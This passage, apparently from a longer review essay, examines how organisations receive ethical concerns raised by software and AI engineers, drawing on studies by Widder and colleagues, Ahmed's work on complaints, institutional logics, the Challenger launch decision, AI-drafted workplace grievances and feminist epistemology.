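We can't infer from this how often companies dismiss ethical concerns. Widder did not draw a random sample, and some of his participants spoke to him after their employers had left their concerns unaddressed. He did not set out to collect their managers' accounts of the same events. Thirteen women are too few to compare reliably with the men, who were not raising the same concerns in the same companies. A researcher could test whether identity changes the response by giving managers the same written concern under different names. Experiments of any kind are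 rare in this field, and Deng and colleagues found only two controlled ones among their 161 papers.

### What software engineers objected to, and what followed

*It's about power*, a 2023 study by Widder and colleagues, shares some of its data with Widder's 2024 study, so it doesn't independently confirm the 2024 findings. The engineer who asked for more skin tones appears in both. But the 2023 study gives much more detail about what people objected to and what they did next.

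The survey was open for 87 days in the summer of 2022. The researchers advertised it on Twitter, on message boards, in channels for people interested in software ethics, on the blog of the programming site Stack Overflow, and at a developers' meetup. The 115 respondents had been programming for 17 years on average, and 80 were men and ten were women. Only one of the 21 interviewees worked for a very large technology company at the time. Most interviewees were building "smart" systems of some kind, but the study was not limited to AI.

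The military work that troubled respondents included navigation software for autonomous drones. Fourteen people had concerns about privacy. For example, one company sent what people typed into a sign-up form to a marketing platform before they had submitted it. Thirteen objected to advertising, including a shop that falsely told customers stock was nearly gone. Eleven objected to surveillance, such as tracking how well grocery workers stayed on task.

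Widder and colleagues sorted these concerns by how much of the organisation's purpose they called into question. Wider concerns were harder to resolve. Engineers who reported a bug questioned very little of that purpose. Those who objected to a feature questioned a decision by a manager or client, and some objected to a whole product or to the business itself. A contractor at a marketing firm, for example, had to build a model to find people likely to take on more debt than they could sustain, and better code would only have made the model better at finding them.

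Some engineers therefore presented their ethical concerns as something else. A researcher who worried about bias and surveillance wanted to move his project from facial identification, which establishes who is in a picture, to facial verification, which checks whether two pictures show the same person. He told his managers that the team had too few people to work on identification, and they agreed to the change. Because he had presented it as a staffing matter, we don't know how they would have responded to the ethical argument.

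Others moved to different projects or resigned. One man who left a contract later heard that the client had cancelled the project. Another turned down a contract and then saw the company hire someone else. He decided it would have been more ethical to take the job and do it badly. These are people's memories of their own conduct, and Widder and colleagues acknowledge that hindsight and the wish to look good may have shaped them.

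### Why people keep quiet

Many worried engineers do not object. IT Brew's *what to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) describes a survey of 421 developers by researchers at the University of Oslo and the Peace Research Institute Oslo. More than half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, and most said they would ignore the problem if work put them in a compromising position. People usually flatter themselves when answering such questions, so the true share who would ignore it may be higher.

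When Widder and colleagues asked what had made it harder to act, one respondent wrote "Money." Others mentioned families and the cost of living. Immigrants can have more to lose. An engineer in the United States on an H-1B visa who loses their job may have to find another quickly or leave the country. Engineers also feared reprisals, such as bad references.

A friendly workplace does not always make it easier to raise concerns. Some respondents found it harder to object because the boss was friendly, and one interviewee said that working remotely had made him care less about his manager's opinion, which made it easier to take his concern further. Others said trust and easy access to executives had helped. The effect may depend on whether friendliness makes disagreement feel safe or rude.

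People may also silence themselves. A professor whom Ahmed calls Patricia had supported students in a collective complaint about sexual harassment, which its opponents cast as feminists spoiling the fun. In her next job, she complained informally about sexism at an away-day and let it drop when nothing happened. She worried about making a fuss because she had already made "a massive fuss" at her previous university. She labelled herself a complainer without needing anyone at the new university to do it, and she now regrets giving up.

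People doing AI ethics work may gradually stop speaking up. The nine practitioners interviewed for *Beyond the Algorithm* often had to justify fairness to employers concerned with deadlines, budgets and performance figures, and their good intentions weakened as projects went on. Nine interviews are too few to establish a general pattern, but they fit the larger studies' findings on priorities.

Lack of knowledge probably keeps others quiet. Deng and colleagues found more than 120 papers in which even people assigned to responsible AI often lacked the necessary expertise. In one paper, practitioners tried to remove bias by deleting people's sex from the data, which often fails because other details correlate with sex. An engineer may rightly suspect that something is wrong without being able to say what. If she proposes a poor remedy, her manager can reject it and use that as an excuse to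 forget the problem.

The survey in *Who Speaks for Ethics?* is more encouraging. Of 123 practitioners who saw ethical issues in their employer's software, 75 felt their opinions on such issues were valued. Only 31 of 116 said that sharing their views with senior colleagues rarely or never influenced the product. People who spoke up more often also reported more influence. This may be because speaking up works, or because people stop speaking up where it doesn't, and a single survey cannot separate these explanations.

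In the same survey, women were more likely than men to feel that their opinions were valued, and Black respondents were more likely to feel this than white respondents. This is the opposite of what we would expect from Ahmed's account. But the two largest groups in the sample were white men from richer countries and Black women from the Global South, so regional differences could easily look like differences of race or gender. The result therefore neither refutes nor supports her account.

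### Why a bug report gets a better reception

A report of a security flaw is bad news too. It takes time to deal with, may delay a release and usually means somebody made a mistake. Yet many software companies invite these reports and even pay strangers for them.

An engineer interviewed by Widder and colleagues found a fault in software that simulated construction cranes. His colleagues took it very seriously and, after a big investigation, traced it to a data entry error. The same engineer lost the argument with a client over the rounded house coordinates. The two jobs may have differed in many ways, but his character cannot fully explain why one group thanked him and the other wanted him to be quiet.

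In the crane case, everyone already agreed on what counted as a failure. There had been several high-profile crane accidents, and nobody wanted another. But the client had asked for the coordinates to be rounded. To accept his objection, she would have had to change her mind about what the software should do, which is much harder than correcting a number. Colleagues can also often reproduce a software fault themselves, so they do not have to take anyone's word for it. A family's loss of insurance would have been harder to reproduce before it happened.

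Even bug reports are unwelcome in some workplaces. Another respondent said that companies outside the technology industry tend to neglect maintenance as long as the software more or less runs. The hospital engineer was also warning about safety, and he had to risk his job because, as he saw it, his manager had "a pile of money sitting on the table". How a warning is received seems to depend on whether the fault threatens something the listeners already want, and on how much they would lose by stopping to fix it.

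An ethics team could borrow from this by reporting a face recognition system's failure on dark skin as a defect in a product that is supposed to recognise faces. But Widder and colleagues warn that tools for spotting ethical issues may confine criticism to a system's design and so help companies avoid scrutiny of their business practices. For example, the payday lender's software could be free of bugs and still make all the loans that troubled its engineer.

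### How far the comparison with harassment holds

AI workers often speak for strangers. This is less common in Ahmed's cases, although her own first report at Goldsmiths was second-hand. An engineer who speaks for strangers has to guess what they need. Some of the payday lender's customers, for example, might have been dismayed that an engineer wanted to close it on their behalf.

Another difference is that universities usually have forms and timetables for complaints, while an engineer who objects to a product may have neither. Ahmed describes how universities can drop a complaint because somebody used the wrong form or missed a date. Without a formal procedure, the engineer avoids that risk, but nobody has to reply to her by a certain day or keep a record. One academic in Ahmed's lecture had to push her university to investigate within its own time limit, and an AI worker may have no such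 limit to cite. She can therefore get a reputation as a complainer without the few protections that a formal complaint provides.

The comparison is weakest when the concern is a forecast. An inquiry into harassment tries to establish what somebody did, while a concern about an unreleased model is about what will happen, and two competent engineers can disagree about the same test results. A manager who launches the model anyway may have considered the objection carefully and decided that the risk was small. A disappointed engineer can mistake this for being ignored.

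One way to tell the difference is to see whether the manager can state the concern and give a reason for rejecting it. The manager in the location-tracking case had heard the concern and could give a reason, though "too much work" is a poor one. The client with the rounded coordinates cut the engineer off before hearing the whole concern.

Some concerns are moral questions rather than predictions. A respondent who built software for training soldiers asked Widder and colleagues, "am I indirectly contributing to the ills of imperialism?" Testing the software could not answer that, and an employer might understand the question and still want the contract. Another respondent's company had a policy that nobody had to work on projects with a military use, so it could let people who objected work on something else without agreeing with them or treating them as difficult.

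## How institutions translate a complaint into their own terms

The researcher who wanted to stop work on facial identification told his managers that the team was short of people, and they agreed. He had translated an ethical concern into a reason they already accepted. When complainers do not do this themselves, a manager, a lawyer or somebody in human resources may do it for them. The new version is usually easier to act on, but it does not always contain the same request.

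### What sociologists mean by an institutional logic

The sociologists Robert Alford and Roger Friedland introduced the term "institutional logic" in 1985 to describe the conflicting practices and beliefs of capitalism, state bureaucracy and democracy. In 1991 they added the family and religion. They argued that each of these institutions has a central logic that shapes what people in it want, how they may pursue it, and how they explain themselves. Friedland (2012) called the 1991 essay "a screed" against theories that explain social life by self-interest and power alone.

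The phrase "institutional logics" became so popular that Thornton and Ocasio (2008), in *Institutional Logics*, complained it had become a buzzword. In 1999 they had defined it as the habits, beliefs and rules that people have built up over time and use to make a living, organise their days and surroundings, and make sense of their lives. One of their examples is health care, which follows the logics of the market, the democratic state and the medical profession. A hospital manager can therefore judge the same treatment by its cost, by whether every citizen can get it, or by what doctors think of it.

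A reason that works in one setting may be useless in another. Thornton and Ocasio borrow an example from the sociologists Luc Boltanski and Laurent Thévenot. A father tries to get his children's attention by telling them how well he directs a project at work. He may be an excellent project manager, but his children do not value him for that. An engineer who tells a sales director that a feature is unjust may have a similar problem.

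Robert Jackall, who studied ethical conflicts in corporations in the 1980s, used "institutional logic" in a more local sense, to mean the rules, rewards and penalties that people in one setting create and learn, or "the way a particular social world works".

Ahmed has a different vocabulary. In "Institutional Mechanics", the first part of *Complaint!*, she describes how policies and procedures operate on a complaint and where they stop it. She is interested in how the university works, and much less in how the values of the market or the family compete inside it. Widder joins the two vocabularies when he reads her as showing that complaints must be "legible to institutional logics". He uses "institutional logics" loosely, roughly in Jackall's sense, to mean whatever an organisation accepts as a good reason.

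In support, Widder quotes a passage about having to make experiences legible in order to be heard. He attributes it to Ahmed, but it appears to come from the chapter by the Goldsmiths students. The students found that the institution expected some of them to show hurt, while for others emotion counted against the complaint. So even a single institution did not apply consistent terms.

Friedland and Alford expected most people to live among several logics at once, and they thought people could use the contradictions between them to change things. This gives a complainer more options than she would have in an organisation with only one set of accepted reasons, where she must use those reasons or fail. An engineer, for example, can argue that a sales target conflicts with her professional duty, and her manager may find both compelling.

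### Three logics around corporate ethics staff

Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019), in *Owning Ethics*, looked for the logics that surround people who work on ethics in technology companies. They interviewed 17 people at well-known companies with more than 1,000 employees and a headquarters or large office in California. Two were outspoken workers with no supervisory duties, and the other 15 were team leaders or senior staff with some formal responsibility for ethics. The researchers also drew on their own fieldwork, including meetings of these "ethics owners", as they called them. (In corporate language, to own something is to be responsible for it.)

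Translation was part of an ethics owner's job. One described turning the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights into a guideline for screening out problematic business clients. Some of the declaration is inevitably lost in translation, but a sales team could not have applied it as it stands.

The first logic Metcalf and colleagues describe is meritocracy, the belief that able people rise to the top and that their ability carries over to other kinds of problems. Some interviewees presented engineers as best placed to judge whether a possible harm was realistic, which also left engineers free to dismiss it. An engineer may well know whether a system can do what a critic fears, but is less likely to know what living with it would be like.

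Technological solutionism is the expectation that a social problem has a technical fix. A senior management consultant told the researchers that a company would not have an issue with its AI if its data was good and it had checked for fairness, reduced bias and kept proper records. Someone who thinks this way will take an ethical complaint to mean that the team missed a step.

Market fundamentalism is the belief that the best solutions succeed in the market and that the market sets the limits of what a company can do. A research leader said that an ethics process had to add value, because otherwise "people literally won't do it, because they don't have to". Another interviewee said that ethics never makes money but can save a lot of it. Within this logic, a person worried about harm to strangers has to describe that harm as a cost to the company in order to be heard.

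Metcalf and colleagues admit that the three logics reinforce each other and are hard to separate. They do not report how many interviewees expressed each one, and they draw the labels partly from earlier criticism of Silicon Valley, so the interviews illustrate the logics better than they test them. People can also use a logic without believing in it. One engineer said that the industry was not a meritocracy, and an ethics owner may talk about customer value only because product managers will listen to it.

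Their most useful warning is that once an institution has translated a complaint into a checklist, completing the checklist can give the impression that ethics "has been done", even when nobody has considered the question the complaint raised.

### How discrimination claims became management problems

Complaint handlers in other industries were translating complaints into their institutions' terms long before technology companies hired ethics owners. For *Internal Dispute Resolution* (1993), Lauren Edelman, Howard Erlanger and John Lande interviewed people who handled discrimination complaints inside American employers. Civil rights law prohibits unequal treatment on particular grounds, such as race and sex, but the handlers tended to understand it as a general standard of fairness, which they considered good management anyway. They wanted to restore smooth working relations and often recast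 discrimination claims as ordinary management problems.

Under this approach, a worker who says her supervisor gives men the best shifts might get a fairer rota and a supervisor who communicates better. She may be satisfied with that. But nobody will have decided whether he discriminated against her, and if the file describes a communication problem, the next woman who complains about him will find it harder to show a pattern.

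Edelman and her colleagues also saw advantages. A complaint handler who thinks in terms of fairness can help someone who has a dreadful manager but no legal claim. The drawback is that discrimination starts to look like a series of personal difficulties.

This evidence is valuable because it comes from people who receive complaints, whose side is missing from most of Ahmed's cases. The handlers were trying to help, which shows that translation can happen without hostility. However, the evidence cannot establish how many of the claims really were about poor management.

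Some translation is unavoidable. In *Stay neutral with AI drafted workplace allegations*, written for SHRM, the American human resources association, the workplace investigator Rachel Reddick says her role "has always required translation", because people's accounts are often incomplete, emotional or disorganised. She separates a complaint's framing, meaning the labels attached to events, from the allegation of what happened and from the evidence. An investigator can set aside the word "discrimination" while she finds out who got which shifts, as long as she later asks why. The handlers in the American companies often seem to have gone wrong by changing what the complaint was about, not just its labels.

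### Challenger and the worry without a number

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, warned NASA against launching Challenger the next morning. The forecast was unusually cold, and they feared the rubber O-rings sealing the booster joints would be too stiff to work. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, later told the Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the disaster, "I was asked to quantify my concerns, and I said I couldn't." He had no data from which to calculate the risk, but he knew that the cold was "away from goodness in the current data base".

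Thiokol at first recommended against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest previous launch, which had seriously damaged the seals. NASA managers challenged this, partly because a launch at 75°F had also damaged a seal. Thiokol's managers then talked among themselves. One told the vice-president of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the company withdrew its objection. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

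The remark about hats fits the sociological theory very closely. The vice-president had the same facts whether he acted as an engineer or a manager, but as a manager he had different reasons to consider. The burden of proof had also shifted. Boisjoly testified that engineers normally had to show that a launch was safe, but this time they had to prove that it was unsafe.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how engineers and managers, following NASA's procedures, had judged the damage acceptable each time they found damaged seals on earlier flights. She rejected the idea that reckless managers had knowingly broken the rules. Together, the engineers and managers had come to define the situation in a way that let them "carry on as if nothing was wrong", which Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance. Metcalf and colleagues fear that technology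 companies could normalise ethical failures in the same way, and point out that NASA at least had a clear idea of which losses were intolerable.

The managers reasonably wanted evidence, and some existed. The Rogers Commission found seal damage after every launch below 61°F, but after only four of 21 warmer ones. The discussion that night had concentrated on flights with damaged seals, and leaving out the undamaged ones hid this pattern. More time might have produced the number NASA wanted. Treating the lack of that number as permission to launch was a worse mistake than leaving out those flights.

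### One worry in four versions

Suppose an engineer named Maya works for a company that sells software for ranking job applicants. She notices that the software rarely ranks people with a career gap of more than a year near the top. She once spent two years looking after her father, and she thinks it is wrong to shut people out of work because they have been ill, raised children or cared for somebody. She wants the company to stop counting gaps against applicants.

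Maya could take this to the company's lawyers as a legal risk. Women leave work to care for children more often than men do, so a penalty for employment gaps might count as discrimination even if nobody intended it. Framing the complaint this way keeps attention on the harm to applicants and may win her an ally who can delay a release. But it does little for a man who lost his job in a recession, because his gap has no obvious connection to a characteristic the law protects. If the lawyers decide the risk is small, the company can carry on, and Maya may never see their advice.

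Maya could describe the problem to the product manager as a defect, since software meant to find good candidates is missing some of them. This description keeps her belief that the model misjudges people, and the company could test that belief by looking at how applicants with gaps perform once hired. But the company might find that they leave slightly sooner on average. The software would then be working as intended, and Maya would still think it unfair to reject a qualified person on that basis.

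The sales team would care more about lost customers. Employers who are short of staff will not want to pay for software that hides good applicants. This argument may get attention quickly, but it barely concerns the applicants themselves, because they are not the customers. The same reasoning supports keeping the filter if a large client likes it.

Finally, Maya could report a bug. Perhaps the software reads a missing date as no experience. A colleague could reproduce and fix that within days, which might help more applicants than a year of arguing about fairness. The fix would not settle whether a gap should count against anyone. The model might still penalise gaps once it reads the dates correctly, and the closed bug report would make her complaint look resolved.

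Each version loses something from the original complaint, because the institution could close it while the model kept rejecting people for their gaps. Depending on the version, a lawyer's opinion, a good performance figure, a satisfied client or a corrected date could be enough.

Translation could also show that Maya was wrong about the cause. A colleague looking for the bug might find that the model ignores employment gaps and ranks people by their knowledge of recent software, which people returning to work often lack. Caring for her father made Maya notice the pattern, but she could not learn the cause from that experience. She might still object to the result, but she would need a different remedy.

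### The case for standard procedures

Organisations have good reasons to make everyone complain in roughly the same way, and equal treatment is probably the best of them. If managers respond to whoever is most moving, or whoever knows them best, people who are shy or inarticulate will lose out. A procedure in which everyone states what happened, when, and what they want done gives these people a better chance. Reddick uses this point to defend looking past a complaint's wording.

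Procedures also place demands on the employer. In Britain, the conciliation service Acas publishes a code on grievances, which the law firm DAC Beachcroft summarises. It covers concerns, problems and complaints that employees raise, so employees don't need to use a special legal phrase. The employer should act promptly, investigate, hold a meeting, give a reasoned decision in writing and offer an appeal. The code is not legally binding, but an employment tribunal can adjust an award by up to 25% if either side unreasonably ignores it.

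People who face an accusation need a standard procedure even more, because they cannot answer the accusation without knowing its details. In Maya's case nobody has accused a person, but the team that built the model should still have a chance to examine her test.

Recording complaints in common categories also lets an organisation compare them. It can notice that the same manager, or the same model, keeps coming up. It can also choose between problems. A company with one free engineer needs some common basis for deciding whether to look at career gaps or at a leak of applicants' medical details. But categories can hide patterns too, as they would if every discrimination claim were filed under "communication".

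Investigators have limited time, so when they have to work out what one complaint is about, other complaints wait longer. A short factual statement is considerate to other complainants as well as convenient for the employer.

These arguments justify asking for dates, facts and a proposed remedy, though not deciding in advance that only legal exposure or lost revenue matters. Maya can explain when she ran her test without changing her complaint, but if she has to explain how much money the company will lose, she has to make a different complaint.

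### Does using the accepted terms strengthen them?

Widder also draws on Ahmed's claim that people who complain in an institution's terms help to entrench those terms. He applies it mainly to the demand for metrics in AI work. He argues that if AI ethics wins respect by appearing objective, it may "in equal and opposite measure" take respect away from people who speak from experience.

This claim is about change over time, and Widder's interviews do not compare the same company before and after. The engineer who wanted more skin tones in virtual reality first brought her team papers on how diversity would keep people coming back to the product. When that failed, she explained that she had seen white hands where her own should have been. The company made the hands grey. Neither argument got her what she asked for. Her case shows that learning the accepted language does not guarantee success,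 but it does not show that the first argument made her colleagues less willing to hear the second.

Later research by Edelman and other colleagues supports the claim better. They found that American judges increasingly treated the existence of a grievance procedure as evidence that an employer had complied with civil rights law, often without examining how well it worked. The courts thus adopted part of the employers' translation of the law into management terms.

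But complainants can also broaden an institution's terms, as they did in the law on sexual harassment. Many judges had regarded harassment at work as a private matter. In the 1970s, American feminists and lawyers, Catharine MacKinnon among them, argued that it was a form of sex discrimination, which the law already prohibited. The Supreme Court agreed in 1986.

What companies accept as a good reason also changes over time. Thornton and Ocasio describe research by the sociologist Neil Fligstein on large industrial firms, where executives from manufacturing, marketing and finance fought over how to run a corporation. Manufacturing executives dominated first, then marketing executives, then finance executives. But they were competing for the top job, which AI ethics reviewers rarely do. *Fields, power, and social skill*, an essay on theories of institutions, argues that institutions usually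 constrain people with few resources, but that these people can sometimes use existing rules in ways nobody intended.

The Campaign Against Racial Discrimination used the official procedure when it sent the Race Relations Board complaints that the Board had to reject, but it did not disguise complaints about housing as complaints about pubs. By contrast, the managers who agreed to drop facial identification because of a staffing problem never learned that anybody had an ethical objection, so they had no reason to think differently about the next such project.

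Entrenchment is therefore a risk, but a complainer can reduce it by stating the original concern alongside the translated one. Maya could report the bug and add that fixing it will not settle whether career gaps should count. Her colleagues may ignore the second point, but they will find it harder to say later that she was only worried about dates. The report will help more if someone outside the team can read it and change the rules.

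### Complaints drafted by AI

Chatbots have made it very easy to put a complaint into official language. In November 2025, the law firm Irwin Mitchell polled 200 human resources professionals for *Over half of UK businesses suspect AI is behind employee complaints*, and 60% suspected that an employee had used AI in at least one grievance. The Global Recruiter's *AI-assisted Workplace Grievances Surge* reports a 2026 survey by Brightmine, which sells guidance to HR departments. The survey found that 87% of British organisations had seen an increase in AI-assisted grievances over the past year, and 88% had seen more formal or legal language over the past two years.

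In *It dramatically increases the time HR has to spend on these things* (Dobson, 2026), the Toronto lawyer Lai-King Hum said that harassment complaints used to state who had done what and when, but may now also quote the legal definition of harassment and argue that the facts meet it. Another Toronto lawyer, Randy Ai, said that "a complaint has become cheap now." He imagined an employee who wants a fourth week of holiday and sends HR a long email accusing the company of breaking the law.

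Employers seem to want more from a complaint than legal language. In Brightmine's survey, 92% of the organisations that received AI-assisted grievances called them overly complex or exaggerated, and a third of HR professionals said grievances in general had become less clear. Reddick received a tightly organised complaint full of legal terms, but when they met, the complainant was vague about important details and withdrew some of the allegations. She writes that AI can improve a complaint's framing without improving the allegation or the evidence. Gordon (2026), in *Strategies for managing the use of AI in employee disputes*, likewise describes long, "legalised" documents with few facts.

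A complaint written with a chatbot can sound official and still give the institution too little to act on. An investigator needs facts she can check, and the chatbot can't supply them because it wasn't there. Legal language may also have worked better in the past because it suggested that the complainant had a lawyer, a union or a lot of determination, which it no longer does.

Nearly all of the evidence on AI-assisted workplace complaints comes from employers and from firms that sell them advice. They may recognise AI use only in clumsy complaints, since good AI-assisted ones are hard to tell from other good complaints. None of the published figures show whether AI-assisted complaints are less often justified than others. Scottish Legal News' *AI-assisted complaints fuel workplace disputes as new employment laws loom* reports a survey of 501 British employers by Gallagher, an insurance and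 consulting firm. Among those with rising disputes over bullying, harassment or discrimination, 33% named AI drafting as a contributing factor.

Some of the extra complaints must also come from people who would otherwise have kept quiet. An employment law expert says in The Irish Times' *AI tools make it ‘quicker and easier’ to submit worker grievance claims* (2026) that chatbots have made Ireland's complaints process "more accessible". Nearly half of the HR professionals in Brightmine's research thought AI could help employees who were unsure how to raise a concern. Mason suggests in *Breaking the AI loop in grievances* (2026) that if employees need AI to write a grievance and HR needs AI to understand it, the grievance process may be at fault.

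The most common grievances in the survey were about managers, bullying and colleagues, so we can learn little from it about concerns over a product. An engineer like Maya might get more out of a chatbot than most people do, because she already has test results and mainly needs help with the framing. A chatbot could write all four of her versions in a minute, but she would still have to notice what each one left out.

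Employers have been slow to respond. In Brightmine's survey, 94% had no guidelines on using AI to write a grievance. One HR professional told the researchers that their organisation was "fighting fire with fire" by using AI to unpick the complaints. In the Wales HR Network's *The Rise of AI-Generated Grievances* (2026), an employment lawyer suggests looking for signs of AI use, such as unusual length or American spelling, but adds that employers have the same duty to deal with the grievance either way. Mason recommends sample letters, a suggested length and perhaps a structured form. These might well help, though they would also give employees a new official style to imitate.

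In *Grievances Written By A Bot*, Churm (2026), who writes about HR teams in the technology industry, advises employers to meet the employee early, ask them to say in their own words what happened and what they want, and agree on what to investigate. She warns that employers cannot dismiss a grievance for being too broad or having little evidence, and must look into every allegation they reasonably can. The meeting translates the complaint again, and Churm expects the real complaint to be narrower than the written grievance. She also tells employers to write down the narrower version and share it with the employee, who can then point out anything missing.

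## Why ethical concerns in AI are asked to take the form of numbers

Roger Boisjoly could not put a number on his worry about the shuttle's seals. Engineers who worry about an AI model usually can, because they can run the model again and count its mistakes, and their colleagues come to expect a count. Widder thinks this expectation does harm when someone makes a located complaint, one grounded in the speaker's own position and experience. His main example is an engineer who wanted more skin tones in virtual reality.

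### The grey hands

People who put on the headset saw a pair of drawn white hands in place of their own. A well-known virtual-reality program already let users change the skin colour and work with one hand, so the only woman of colour on the team asked her colleagues to offer the same options. These were clearly feasible, and she thought they would benefit people the team was working with.

The papers she found on diversity and returning users were a sensible choice for a company that wanted more users, although, as Widder points out, she had to do the extra work of finding the papers. When the papers failed, she described her own reaction to the white hands. They had bothered her even though she was one of the developers, and she thought they might bother a customer more.

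Speaking from experience gave her a different problem. She felt her identity made the subject easier to raise, but also easier for her colleagues to dismiss. She thought she could come across as "intense" and did not want to "rock the boat too much". Pressing the point might confirm that impression, but the team could forget the subject if she didn't.

Her colleagues said nobody had asked for the change, although she had just asked for it herself. Widder concludes that they counted only requests from paying customers. To answer the objection, she would have had to produce customers who wanted the feature, but people put off by the hands may have stopped using the product without writing in to say why.

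She disliked the grey hands the company settled on and called the result "colorblind". Grey at least removed the white default and was probably much cheaper than a menu of skin colours, but it didn't help people with one hand.

A lack of numbers may not have been the obstacle. Her colleagues rejected both the published research and the personal account, and Widder does not report that anyone asked her for a metric. The team could easily have asked twenty users, or estimated how many of its customers had darker skin. She had no customer demand to point to, and a company that wants such demand may be no more interested in a statistic than in a personal account.

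### The model card that fills itself in

Another of Widder's participants, an AI engineer reviewing his organisation's template for model cards, did want numbers. It troubled him that so much of a card was "subjective", because another person with the same card, data and model might give a different answer. His team had been writing software to run the model and calculate figures for the card instead, and he had not yet worked out whether the card needed any human input.

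He was right about the part of the card that reports error rates. If two engineers report different rates for the same model on the same test data, one of them has probably made a mistake, and software would make fewer mistakes. But a card also lists the uses a model is meant for. If two engineers disagree about whether a model is fit to rank job applicants, their disagreement may be the most useful thing the card could record. Widder notes that the people who proposed model cards wanted standardised reporting to help people in different institutions ask questions, and saw it as one technique among several.

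Other participants cited books and studies to give their points authority. In a group discussion about AI ethics that Widder watched, people cited *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, *Bowling Alone* and "a study done way back in 1990s, 1998 or 96, something like that," a description too vague to make the study easy to find.

The maker of realistic deepfakes wanted an "objective" conversation about their benefits and disadvantages. It bothered him that public debate concentrated on faked politicians when most deepfakes are pornography made without the consent of the person shown. He put the share at about 90%, but then asked how many users were making it and said that no one knew. Without that figure, he could more easily set aside the harm he had just identified as the most common. A legislator deciding how much to spend on the problem needs to know how widespread it is, but a woman who finds herself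 in one of the videos does not need the figure to know that somebody has wronged her.

Companies also struggle to get people to fill in the form at all, which is a more basic problem than subjective answers. The data scientist who skipped the section on fairness is an example. The performance targets that Deng and colleagues found at some companies should help, but they could also reward people for cards that only look complete. Automation has the same weakness, because software will fill in whatever it can calculate and make the rest of the card easier to overlook. A company could test this by having several engineers and a program document the same model separately, then checking which card best predicted the complaints that arrived after release.

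### Rooms where experience counted

Some of Widder's participants had found places where they could speak from experience without first having to put it in other terms. One had organised a discussion of AI ethics for women colleagues only. She said harm from technology felt like part of people's lives there, while elsewhere it was "an abstract intellectual conversation". She raised foreign intervention, which she thinks about partly because her family comes from Latin America. She contrasted the women-only discussion with discussions at work that included men, who "take up space in particular ways".

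An anthropologist remembered the opposite experience in an AI ethics class where students took turns leading discussions of the news. Men signed up to lead the discussion of an article about Google knowing that a woman is pregnant before she does. They talked about periods and pregnancy as if everyone in the room knew the same amount about them, though the anthropologist had given birth. Men can say true and useful things about what a company should do with health data, but the class did not make room for someone who could have told them more.

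She had a similar complaint about a more recent conversation, which left no room to discuss a street vendor she knew of who sold juice at a busy gathering spot until delivery apps took his trade. She called this an "epistemic kind of violence", which seems a strong term for a discussion with too narrow an agenda. The juice seller would not have taken part even if the agenda had been broader. She would have been speaking for him, as engineers speak for the strangers who use their products.

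The woman who organised the women-only discussion said it helped to assume that everyone there was "on the same page". This makes people more candid, but it also makes disagreement less likely, and an absent product team learns nothing. A company developing a body-scanning product did use personal experience in its design. Its developers volunteered to be scanned, so they knew how personal it feels to have a machine measure your body. They also knew that a scan could worsen users' worries about their bodies, and they wrote a tutorial warning people that the results might shock them. The developer who described this attributed it to a shared "passion for the user, for the customer". The company learned something it wanted to know about its customers from its developers' own reactions, and the woman with the white hands offered her team the same kind of evidence.

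### Seeing from somewhere

Widder bases his defence of such evidence on feminist writing about science. In *Situated Knowledges*, Haraway (1988) argues that people always see from a particular body in a particular place. A microscope or a satellite extends what they can see, but somebody still decides where to point it. She calls the pretence of seeing everything from nowhere a "god trick", and she objects to it mainly because it is hard to hold people responsible for a position they claim not to have. Grey hands look similarly neutral, although a particular team chose them after rejecting the alternatives.

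Haraway also rejects relativism, the idea that every view is as good as any other, describing it as "a way of being nowhere while claiming to be everywhere equally". She wants to keep objectivity, and thinks people get closer to it by saying where they stand and comparing what they can see from there. She thinks people with little power often notice what the powerful overlook, but she warns against romanticising them. Their standpoints are not "innocent", she writes, and need the same critical examination as anybody else's.

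Widder goes further and calls sharing lived experience "the preeminent and most true form" of AI ethics practice. Haraway's essay gives good grounds for accepting experience as evidence, but not for ranking it first before anyone has examined it.

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman spent twenty years at a multinational corporation, much of it among the people who designed its technology. In *Located Accountabilities in Technology Production*, Suchman (2000) describes how designers come to practise "design from nowhere", supplying solutions to users they have never met. They may be close to their colleagues and employer but cut off from anyone who might seriously challenge their work. She instead proposes located accountability, in which designers would work out where they stand in the long chain of people who build, install, adapt and use a system, and answer for their own part in it. They would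 have to give up the idea that they control the result, which she says was always an illusion.

AI development makes this harder because engineers build systems from many existing pieces of software. Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers and found that they often did not regard the questions in responsible AI guidelines as theirs to answer. In *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) heard the same from a developer of technology to combat human trafficking, who said that its ethics were a matter for the "applicator". He couldn't know every use in advance, but he could have told the next person in the chain what he had tested the software on, which people he had left out, and whom to contact when it failed. Error rates would be very useful in such a statement, so located accountability is not an argument against measurement.

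### Who decides what counts

Epistemic power is the power to decide what counts as knowledge and whose knowledge is believed. Widder takes the idea from the philosopher Kristie Dotson. In *Conceptualiser l'oppression épistémique* (2018), a French translation of her English essay, Dotson explains that this power often accompanies money or political office but can exist without them. A junior data scientist with a good chart may have more of it in a product meeting than a senior colleague from human resources.

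Dotson classifies the ways people are excluded from knowledge by how much would have to change to include them. *The Unlevel Knowing Field* (Bailey, 2014) gives examples. Sometimes people apply adequate standards unfairly, as when American senators doubted Anita Hill's testimony about sexual harassment and never called the witnesses who could have supported it. They only needed to treat her as they would have treated someone they respected. In other cases, a concept is missing. Before anyone coined the term "sexual harassment", women had no exact public word for what was happening to them at work, and fixing that required new vocabulary.

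The hardest case arises when a group's whole way of thinking prevents its members from seeing what is wrong with it. They can then absorb one objection after another without changing anything important. Dotson calls this resilience, and she doesn't consider it all bad, because people need fairly stable ways of making sense of the world to learn anything, or even to notice that they have to change.

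A rule that only customers' requests count might be resilient in this way. It excludes people who left because of the product, so the company never collects the evidence that would show the rule is a mistake. But a group can also resist an objection because the objection is wrong, and the two situations feel much the same from inside the group. Dotson offers no test for telling them apart. She says she is trying to define epistemic oppression, not prove that it exists, so she uses Plato's allegory of the cave instead of real cases. Researchers can use her essay to decide what to look for in an AI company, but they still have to investigate whether it is there.

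Bailey criticizes Dotson for relying too heavily on the intellect. She suggests that poetry, song or prayer may sometimes reach people whom arguments do not. In software, for example, a white developer who spent an afternoon using dark-skinned virtual hands might have understood the request better than one who read the papers.

### Gender Shades

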